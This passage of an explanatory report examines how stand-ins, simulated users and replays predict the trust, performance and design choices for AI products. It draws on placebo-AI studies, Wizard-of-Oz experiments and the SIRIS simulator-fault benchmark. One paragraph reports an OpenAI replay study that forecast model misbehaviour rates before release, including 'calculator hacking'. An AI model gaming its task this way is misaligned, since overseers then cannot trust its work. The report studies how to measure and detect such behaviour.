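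Users may well become more careful once they notice errors, but a test on an accurate stand-in is a poor way to find out. If 20 people each get 20 answers, only about 20 of the 400 answers will be wrong. If users accept 18 of those, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent, even if the 20 cases are independent. With the finished assistant, which would get 20 of every 100 answers wrong, users could therefore accept anywhere from 14 to 20 wrong answers per 100. A stand-in with the same error rate as the planned system would produce 80 wrong answers in the test and give a much better estimate.

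A stand-in's wording could also affect how many wrong answers users accept, because a language model can write just as fluently and confidently when it is wrong. If the finished assistant got 20 answers in 100 wrong, and confident wording raised the share of those that users accepted from 60 to 90 per cent, they would accept 18 wrong answers instead of 12. This matters most when the product will sound different from the stand-in, for example by using short fixed phrases.

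The studies of talking assistants and robots don't isolate the effect of wording on trust. Drivers in the simulator had more affective trust in ChatGPT than in the scripted assistant, but the two differed in what they could talk about as well as in how they sounded. Talking longer doesn't always improve ratings either. At the aquarium, GPT-4o spoke for about twice as long at a time as the human operators and was rated lower. A designer could test wording directly by preparing a short, hedged version and a long, confident version of each answer, then comparing how often users accept right and wrong answers in each version.

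### Trust in nine traffic situations

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a system that doesn't exist yet, though nobody can measure it. Walker and colleagues used such estimates for a small automated car that a Dutch research programme was developing for a university campus. Three of its engineers used diagrams of nine traffic situations to rate, from 1 to 5, how reliably the finished car would handle each one. Then 62 people with no experience of automated cars rode through the same situations in a driving simulator. The researchers paused the simulation just before the car had to act and asked people how sure they were, from 1 to 5, that it could handle the situation.

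| Situation | Users' trust (median) | Engineers' rating (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary bus | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 |
| Junction with a crossing truck | 4 | 3 |
| Uphill road with a hidden view | 5 | 4 |
| Each of the other four | 4 | 4 |

Users trusted the car significantly less than the engineers did in the first three situations and significantly more at the junction and on the hill. These differences nearly cancel out across all nine situations, where the medians average 3.8 for users and 3.9 for engineers. A designer who asked only for one overall score would therefore have thought the users' trust was about right.

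The engineers' ratings are a weak standard because there were only three engineers, they disagreed widely about the roundabout, and they were judging a car that wasn't ready for the road. A one-point gap could also arise because the two groups answered different questions and used the scale differently, but that would explain gaps in one direction more easily than gaps in both.

People's general trust in automated vehicles also rose slightly during the session, from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7. They had seen the car approach nine difficult situations smoothly but never saw it handle one. A stand-in that performs well on easy tasks could similarly raise users' trust without giving them any evidence about how it handles hard ones.

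Better calibration can also mean less trust. Walker and colleagues cite a simulator study by Helldin and colleagues in which some drivers saw a display of the car's estimated ability to keep driving itself. These drivers trusted the car less than the others did and spent less time watching the road, but they took back control faster when they had to. A designer who chose the version with the highest trust score would have rejected this display.

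### When there is no AI at all

People's expectations can improve their ratings of a system before it does anything useful. In medicine, a placebo is a sham treatment, such as a sugar pill, that makes patients feel better because they expect it to. Several research groups have tested whether a supposed AI has a similar effect.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people unscramble words online. In the first experiment, they told one group that the puzzles would adapt to their errors, and another that an AI would detect their stress through the webcam and adapt the puzzles to it. A third group expected no adaptation. All three groups got the same 20 puzzles.

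Among the 255 people in the analysis, those who heard the story about errors expected to do better than the third group and rated their performance higher afterwards. Both effects were fairly small (r = 0.24 and 0.17, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium). The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. The groups solved between 68 and 71 per cent of the puzzles, and neither story significantly affected how many they solved.

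In the second experiment, 75 people each did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without. This time the story raised people's ratings of their own performance, which averaged 1.4 points higher out of 7 with the AI. The gap was about as wide after the puzzles as before. Before starting, people expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without. They solved about 24.5 and 24.3, so on average they predicted their performance with the AI accurately but underestimated how they would do without it. Comparing a new assistant with no assistant can therefore make the assistant look better by lowering people's opinion of working without it.

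People who expected a larger benefit from the AI also did better with it (r = 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues take as partial support for an effect on performance. Practice could also explain the correlation. Participants gave each estimate just before the puzzles it referred to, so those who did the AI round second may have both expected more and solved more because they had already practiced.

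Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to reverse the effect. They asked 64 people to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen. They told about half that an AI had made earlier users worse at the task and more stressed, and the rest that it had helped. Both groups thought they got more letters right with the supposed AI switched on, with no clear difference between the groups. Combining estimates from before and after the task, participants thought they got an average of 142 out of 200 right with it on and 130 with it off.

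People also reacted slightly faster with the AI "on" (604 milliseconds instead of 611), which Kloft and colleagues count as a placebo effect on behaviour. The evidence is weaker than their analysis suggests. Their main test of speed used more than 20,000 individual reactions and allowed for differences in people's overall speed, but apparently not for differences in how much the supposed AI changed it. They report a standardised difference of 0.12 for 58 people, which is only about 0.9 standard errors in a simple comparison of each person's two averages. The effect was also no different for people who said afterwards that they hadn't believed in the AI, which is odd if belief caused it.

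In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description and said how they expected to perform. On a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral, those who first had to pass a quiz on the description rated their prospects with the AI at 4.6, while the others rated theirs at 5.1. The quiz removed about half of the optimism on this question, so some people may have stayed hopeful simply because they hadn't taken in the warning.

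Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, with the same mouse supposedly guided by predictive AI, and with the same mouse supposedly guided by an AI that read signals from a sensor on the student's other hand.

| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (out of 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Usability afterwards (out of 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
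| Workload afterwards (out of 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |

The labels raised expectations by two points, but nothing the researchers measured afterwards improved significantly. The biosensor's lower usability score was significant in one test but not in another. If the difference is real, people may have felt let down, or they may just have disliked keeping one hand on a sensor. In interviews, though, many participants described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick. Designers who rely on users' comments may therefore see a benefit that standard questionnaires don't show.

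A placebo effect from outside AI was much smaller when researchers tried to repeat it. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had a control setting, even one that didn't work. The sham setting raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar slider on 762 people, and the largest gap between any two versions of the feed was about 0.13 points on the same scale. Only 28 per cent of the people given the sham slider used it, which partly explains the small average effect. But two follow-ups with 123 Twitter users, which copied the original more closely, also found only a small effect.

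Expectation can also affect how people act. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa and colleagues (2023) had 30 people play a gambling card game with and without a device that supposedly enhanced their thinking. According to Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, most players thought the device had helped, and this belief led them to take greater risks. The researchers had rigged the game so that players rarely turned over a losing card, which left them little chance to discover that the device did nothing.

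The effect of the word "AI" on later ratings ranged from roughly nothing to more than a point out of seven, depending on the task and the question, so these experiments don't support a standard correction for it. The effect seems strongest when people directly compare their performance with and without the AI. A designer can measure it for a particular product by adding a control group that gets a basic version with the same description. Suppose people rate the stand-in at 4.4 out of 5, a basic version labeled as AI at 4.1, and the same basic version without the label at 3.6. The label then accounts for 0.5 of the stand-in's 0.8-point advantage over the unlabeled version. Jamie, the GPT-4 persuasion chatbot, was rated highly without a comparison of this kind.

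The finished product will also carry the AI label, so its first customers will have the same expectations as the test users. That is a good reason to keep the label in a test that predicts first impressions. But the 0.5 points would be no reason to pay for the more capable version, because the basic one would get them too.

### Hidden and visible operators

Although expectations matter, the evidence is mixed on whether test users must be kept unaware of the person or model behind the system. Kotsios, Asteriou and Wintersberger (2024), in *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard*, studied pedestrians crossing in front of a remote-controlled vehicle. In one condition, participants saw only the vehicle, which seemed to drive itself. In the other, they could see the operator holding the remote control and were asked to imagine that the vehicle was automated. Trust, acceptance, user experience and crossing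 behaviour were similar in both conditions.

Kotsios and colleagues advise care in interpreting results when a study simulates errors and participants know that a person is controlling the vehicle remotely. One likely reason is that a pedestrian who sees the vehicle brake too late can blame the operator and go on trusting the technology. Similarly, test users who know that a general-purpose chatbot is standing in for the product may blame the chatbot for mistakes and assume that the company will fix them.

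People may mistake a stand-in for the real system even after being told that a human operates it. IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief* describes a Stanford study in which a partition hid the driver of an ordinary car from the passenger. The consent form said a licensed driver would be operating the car at all times, but eight of the 35 passengers believed it was driving itself. The researchers began to suspect this only when they watched the videos later. They thought the data looked the same whether or not people knew about the driver, but a comparison with only eight believers could miss a sizeable difference.

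In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), a robot advised 29 adults who were playing Connect 4 against a computer. A hidden person controlled the robot in every case. The robot told nine people that it was autonomous, told 11 that a human was controlling it, and told the other nine neither. Afterwards, only seven of the 20 people who had heard one of these statements said they believed it.

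Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, but there were signs that reliance did. In the second round, people who had heard that the robot was autonomous followed its advice less than those who had heard nothing. In the third, people who had heard about the human followed it less. Both results were borderline significant (p = 0.05), and with nine possible comparisons, at least one such result would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The study is too small to settle whether disclosure changes reliance, but it illustrates why designers should record what users do as well as how they rate the system.

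### After the first failure

Many test users never see the stand-in fail. If it is right 95 per cent of the time and each person gets ten answers, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If the finished system is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Most of the trust ratings from the test would therefore come from people who had seen no errors, although most customers would see at least one in their first ten answers.

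The same failure can also affect people differently. Nasir and colleagues set up the second round of Connect 4 so that the robot gave slightly worse advice and the player always lost. In the third round, people who had been told that the robot was autonomous followed its advice more than before, while those who had been told that a human controlled it followed its advice less. Neither change was significant. Nasir and colleagues suggest that the first group may have blamed the loss on ignoring the robot and the second on listening to it.

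To learn how trust recovers after an error, a designer could have the stand-in make a planned mistake on the fifth of 20 tasks and compare how often users accept its advice before and after. This would show their immediate reaction, but not whether they come back the next day or whether a tenth mistake does more damage than the first. Testing those would take repeated sessions over days or weeks, which would also give users more time to discover that the supposed AI is a stand-in.

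The test itself can damage trust in the eventual product. Rosén, Billing and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field*, argue that participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study need to understand what the robot can really do, because the study shapes what they expect from robots later. If those robots fall short, participants may lose trust in them. Rosén and colleagues think researchers may therefore have a duty to be open about a robot's abilities. They present this as an ethical concern and didn't test it. A study that Nasir and colleagues cite offers some support, since children who learned at the end of a session that a person had been operating the robot then thought it less intelligent.

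Test users are especially likely to expect too much of a planned product when a language model stands in for it, because the model can hold a far better conversation than many such products will. If a car assistant will understand only 50 commands, the designer should tell the test drivers so and show them the commands before they go home. Otherwise some of them may buy the car expecting the assistant they talked to in the simulator.

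## Which faults in a stand-in change the design decision

A test with a stand-in can show which of two car assistant designs a company should build, even if test drivers trust the stand-in more than they will trust the finished assistant. Suppose design A scores 80 out of 100 on the stand-in and design B scores 74. The company wants the better design and won't launch anything that would score below 75.

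| | Design A | Design B | Better design | Reaches 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the stand-in | 80 | 74 | A | A only |
| True score if the stand-in adds 10 to both | 70 | 64 | A | Neither |
| True score if it adds 12 to A and 2 to B | 68 | 72 | B | Neither |

If the stand-in inflates both scores by 10, A is still the better choice, but the company launches an assistant that misses its own minimum by 5 points. If it inflates A by 12 and B by only 2, the company also picks the wrong design. In general:

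true lead of A = measured lead − (error for A − error for B)

A leads B by 6 points in the stand-in evaluation, so the choice between them reverses if the stand-in favours A by more than 6. Overrating both designs by 40 points would not change the choice, but underrating B alone by 7 would reverse it. Whether A meets the minimum score depends only on the error in A's own score, and A falls short if the stand-in overrates it by more than 5 points. These thresholds are the same whether an error comes from poor fidelity or from a build difference.

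A stand-in's errors tend to affect two designs unequally when one design relies more on whatever the stand-in gets wrong. If drivers talk to design A and press buttons on design B, a stand-in that never mishears anyone inflates only A's score. If drivers talk to both designs and the designs differ only in the length of their answers, the same fault probably affects them about equally.

A robotics experiment in *PrimeSim* (2026) found both problems. It used eight robot control programs, whose success rates in a standard simulator ranged from 29 to 85 per cent. Each program was also run in two learned simulators, which are models trained to predict what happens when the robot moves. One ranked all eight correctly and was never more than 7 points off. The other scored the three best programs at 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 per cent, when their true rates were 79, 82 and 85, so the best program came last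 of the three. Picking the 82 per cent program over the 85 per cent one would have mattered little, since 3 points is only about one standard error with 300 trials per program. But a rule requiring 75 per cent would have rejected all three.

### Simulated users who change with the design

When a model also plays the users, errors can differ between designs for another reason. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out about a person, and the design under test can influence what it fills in. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. Higher satisfaction with the second coach could then mean only that its user was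 easier to please.

To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something the design can't have changed, such as their race. In an invented example, 60 per cent of the first coach's users say they played sport at school, compared with 35 per cent of the second's. Neither coach can have caused that, so the test has compared two different groups of people. Some difference will always arise by chance, but 25 percentage points would be a clear warning in a large sample. Adding personal details relevant to the test, such as how often the man exercises, to the prompt reduced the problem. Less relevant details sometimes made it worse.

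Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) checked simulated users against decisions a company had already made. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, they re-ran 67 past marketing tests in which real customers had seen one of two versions of an advertisement. For each test, a language model played 1,000 of those customers, using their profiles, and decided whether each would click on either version.

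The simulated effects were much too large, but they went in the same direction as the real ones 70 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for always predicting that the new version would do better. Even a repeat of the real test would have agreed with the original only 69 per cent of the time. The simulation led to the same decision as the real test (launch, reject or inconclusive) in 41 per cent of cases. Random guessing would have matched it in 33 per cent, and the standard error was 6 points, so the simulation may not have helped with the decision.

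Hut and Masoero then corrected the simulation using the customers' real behaviour before each test. On 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold, which makes the typical error about nine times smaller. But if each simulated customer either clicks or doesn't, this kind of correction only shrinks the predicted difference between the versions and can't change which one wins. So it would help a company that needs to know whether an effect is big enough to matter, but not one whose simulation favours the wrong version.

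### One fault with two outcomes

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested whether language models can tell when a simulator's fault changes the best design. In each problem, which concerns the computers that run language models for customers, the models had to choose which of four designs gives the shortest delay, measured as the time within which 95 per cent of requests get a response.

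The researchers changed one calculation in a working simulator in seven different ways and used the faulty copies to build 29 pairs of problems. The problems in each pair have the same four designs, the same fault and the same recommendation from the faulty simulator, but different workloads. The intact simulator recommends the same design as the faulty one on one workload, which upholds the recommendation, and a different design on the other, which overturns it.

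In one pair of designs, four copies of a language model share the incoming requests. Each copy stores the beginnings of prompts it has processed, which saves time when a new prompt starts the same way. One design sends each request to the least busy copy, and the other sends it to the copy that has stored the longest matching beginning. The faulty simulator underestimates how much stored text a copy can reuse because it rounds the amount down to a multiple of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), while the real system works in blocks of 16.

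| Delay in seconds | Upheld: faulty | Upheld: intact | Overturned: faulty | Overturned: intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least busy copy | 1.050 | 0.703 | 0.326 | 0.230 |
| Longest matching beginning | 1.597 | 1.233 | 0.552 | 0.180 |

On the workload where the recommendation is upheld, the fault adds 0.347 seconds to one design and 0.364 to the other, so the errors almost cancel. On the workload where it is overturned, the fault adds 0.096 and 0.372 seconds. The difference, 0.276 seconds, exceeds the 0.226-second lead in the faulty simulator, so the true order is the reverse. Requests in this workload share longer beginnings and arrive further apart, so reuse matters more and busyness matters less. The size of the error on the recommended design doesn't show whether the recommendation is right, because the faulty simulator overstates that design's delay by 49 per cent where the recommendation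 is right and by 42 per cent where it is wrong.

Hwang and colleagues gave these problems to 13 language models, three times each. The models could read the faulty simulator's code and predictions, but nobody told them what had changed. If U is the percentage of upheld problems a model gets right and O is the percentage of overturned ones, then:

judgment J = (U + O)/2

disposition D = (U − O)/2

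Judgment measures a model's overall accuracy. Disposition is positive when the model does better on problems where it should follow the simulator, and negative when it does better on problems where it should not.

| | U | O | J | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the simulator | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 |
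| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 |

(The scores come from exact counts, so the last digit can differ from a calculation with the rounded percentages.)

Gemini 3.5 Flash almost always followed the simulator. If the test had included only problems where the simulator's recommendation was upheld, Gemini would have looked better than GPT-6 Astra, which got nearly everything right but rejected a few sound recommendations.

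Half the problems are overturned because Hwang and colleagues built them in pairs, so these scores don't measure how often a simulator's faults matter in practice. If only one fault in ten changed the best design, a reviewer who always followed the simulator would be right 90 per cent of the time. At the rates in the table, GPT-6 Astra would be right about 93 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol about 80. A reviewer who is good at catching bad recommendations can therefore do more harm than good when most recommendations are sound.

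### Finding a fault and judging its effect

Of the 2,262 responses, 1,238 identified the fault, but about a quarter of those (319) still chose a wrong design. The model kept a bad recommendation in 190 of these, abandoned a good one in 102, and replaced a bad one with another wrong design in 27.

GPT-5.6 Terra found the rounding fault in two separate attempts at the same upheld problem. In one, it weighed the lost reuse against the benefit of avoiding busy copies and kept the right design. In the other, it noted that the fault penalised the matching design and switched to that design, although it was 75 per cent slower. In another problem, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated that the recommended design's delay would be 3.03 seconds without the fault, instead of 2.83. That was still shorter than the next best design's 3.47 seconds, so Sol kept the recommendation. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same fault but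 switched designs without estimating its size.

Telling models to look for faults made them more likely to judge a problem overturned, but not much better at telling overturned problems from upheld ones. When Hwang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against a description of the real system, the model identified the fault in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It got 25 more overturned problems right but 16 more upheld problems wrong.

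A more specific instruction worked better. In two follow-up tests, the researchers asked models whether the fault affected all the designs equally and whether there was evidence that it overturned the leading design's advantage. Correct answers rose from 89 to 97 out of 120 in one test and from 90 to 97 in the other, with gains on both types of problem. Each test used only five pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a design team could easily ask its own reviewers the same two questions.

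*SIRIS* tests numerical simulators, so applying it to language-model stand-ins is an analogy. The arithmetic of equal and unequal errors still applies because it holds for any scores, but the percentages don't. The models in these tests could read the faulty line of code, and the right answers came from an intact simulator, though nobody checked them on real hardware. A designer with a stand-in has no faulty line to read and no intact simulator to compare against, so judging whether a fault matters is probably harder.

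### Checking whether the choice holds

The simplest check is to repeat the test with other models and prompts. Seshadri and colleagues found that their agent's success rate moved by almost nine points when they changed the model playing the customers, and they recommend reporting results for several models. A shift of that size is larger than A's lead of 6, but it would reverse the choice only if it affected A and B differently.

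*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows that there are many reasonable ways to set up such a simulation, and that their results can differ widely. Models answered two psychological questionnaires in place of 85 people, using 252 combinations of model, randomness or reasoning setting, background information and way of presenting the questions. Combinations that matched the people well in one respect often matched them badly in another. Cummins also re-ran part of a published study with 66 combinations, and the correlation between the simulated and human results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

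A team that tries enough combinations may therefore find one that favours the design it already prefers. It can avoid this by choosing the combinations before it sees any scores and reporting all of them. If A wins with every model, one model's quirks probably don't explain the result, but faults that the models share still could. Zhou and colleagues found that models often rated conversations more favourably than people did, and averaging ratings from several such models wouldn't remove that bias. The bias would matter mainly when a design has to reach a minimum score, unless the models inflated one design's ratings more than the other's.

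#### Replaying recorded sessions

With a replay, every version of the stand-in faces the same user. Gmeiner and colleagues had videos of 15 earlier sessions in which people worked on a mechanical design. They could stop a video anywhere, have GPT-4o write a message based on what had happened so far, then change the prompt and try the same moment again. Before that, they had put the model's messages in a table beside those a human wizard had sent, but they couldn't tell from the table whether a well-written message would have helped. The drawback of replay is that the recorded user can't react, so it doesn't show what people would do after getting each version's message.

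OpenAI researchers used replay on a much larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared how often the new model misbehaved in these replies with how often it misbehaved after release. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

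The rates themselves were harder to predict. For one behaviour, which the researchers call "calculator hacking", the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. If the company had set a limit of 10, a model that exceeded it would have passed on the forecast. Across all 20 behaviours the researchers tracked for GPT-5.4, the replays were not clearly better than assuming that the old rates would continue. Replay therefore seems most useful for predicting the direction of a large change, and much less reliable for checking whether a rate will stay within a limit.

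#### Letting a person approve or withhold messages

Having a person screen the model's messages protects test users from its mistakes but makes the results harder to interpret. In the SocraBot study, ten people with mechanical engineering backgrounds designed an engine bracket, five with an early version of the assistant and five with a revised one. Gmeiner and colleagues scored each bracket on five criteria. The average score was 1.6 with the early version and 4.4 with the revised one, compared with 1.0 for five people in an earlier study who had no assistant. Every bracket made with the revised version scored higher than every bracket made with the early one, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

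In the revised version, though, the wizard could also correct the model's guess about which part of the task the person was working on, and did so about half the time. The wizard also decided when to send messages. The 4.4 is therefore a score for the model and the wizard together, and a fully automatic SocraBot would probably do worse. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrections, because the prompts had also changed and the wizard had more practice.

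A company shouldn't rely on the 4.4 score to decide whether to launch SocraBot, but it can learn a lot from the sessions about what to improve next. The model wrote satisfactory messages once it had the right part of the task, so the guess at that part needs fixing. When comparing two designs, the team should also count how often the person steps in for each. If A needed 40 corrections and B needed five, the person has hidden more of A's faults than B's.

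#### Replacing one part at a time

The OpenAI researchers also separated their sources of error. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after its release, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay set-up, such as imperfect copies of the tools. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations to measure the effect of using out-of-date conversations. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it introduced, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The two sources of error sometimes partly cancelled each other.

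A designer can do something similar by connecting finished components, one at a time, to the stand-in. Suppose the company plugs in its real speech recogniser, and A falls from 80 to 71 while B, which uses buttons, falls from 74 to 73. The company should now prefer B, and it knows this before building the rest of either design. It makes sense to start with the component that one design relies on much more than the other.

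Replacing one simulated part with the real component may not be enough to settle the design decision, because replacing the next part could move the scores back. Testing every combination of four parts, each either simulated or real, would take 16 versions, so most teams will have to choose a few. But real components can also expose hazards the stand-in missed, such as a server that times out, and changing the prompt or replaying old conversations may never reveal these.

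### What reporting guidelines would reveal

Outsiders can judge whether a fault mattered only if they know what the stand-in was. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, wrote guidelines for this after a workshop at a 2024 robotics conference. They include some of the researchers who proposed Scarecrows. They recommend that any paper on a robot with a language model inside it should answer at least six questions:

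- Which model did the researchers use, and which version?
- Why did they use a language model, and why that one?
- Did they evaluate the model separately, or only as part of the whole system?
- Is the model a Scarecrow, or do they recommend it for real use?
- What does the model do in the robot, and how does it connect to the rest?
- What are the ethical implications, including risks to privacy and reliability?

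They also want researchers to publish the exact prompts and the dates on which they used the model.

Their sample report describes an imaginary study in which a robot helps someone assemble a toy, and GPT-4o turns spoken instructions into movements. The researchers admit that they didn't assess the model separately and that they plan to replace it with a smaller one. Readers can tell from this that nobody measured the model's fidelity and that there will be a build difference. But the report follows the guidelines without including the size of either error or whether the errors would affect one robot design more than another.

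Full disclosure doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat a study, as Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 papers about language models. The reviewers could run only five of the 18 studies that used OpenAI models and came with supporting files, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. One difficulty is that a commercial model's behaviour can change while its version name stays the same.

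Baltes and colleagues recommend adding an open model as a baseline and checking models' output against human judgement. A team can keep its own copy of an open model, so others could repeat that part of the test years later. The repeated test would still be unfair if the stand-in never mishears anyone, because a second team with the same model and prompts would overrate the talking design just as the first did.

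None of the six questions covers whether a fault in the stand-in would change the design decision. A design team could address this by publishing the scores of the designs it rejected and stating how much the stand-in would have to favour the winner for correcting that bias to reverse the choice. For A and B, that margin is 6 points, and a reader who knows how often the real speech recogniser mishears people could judge whether it is enough.
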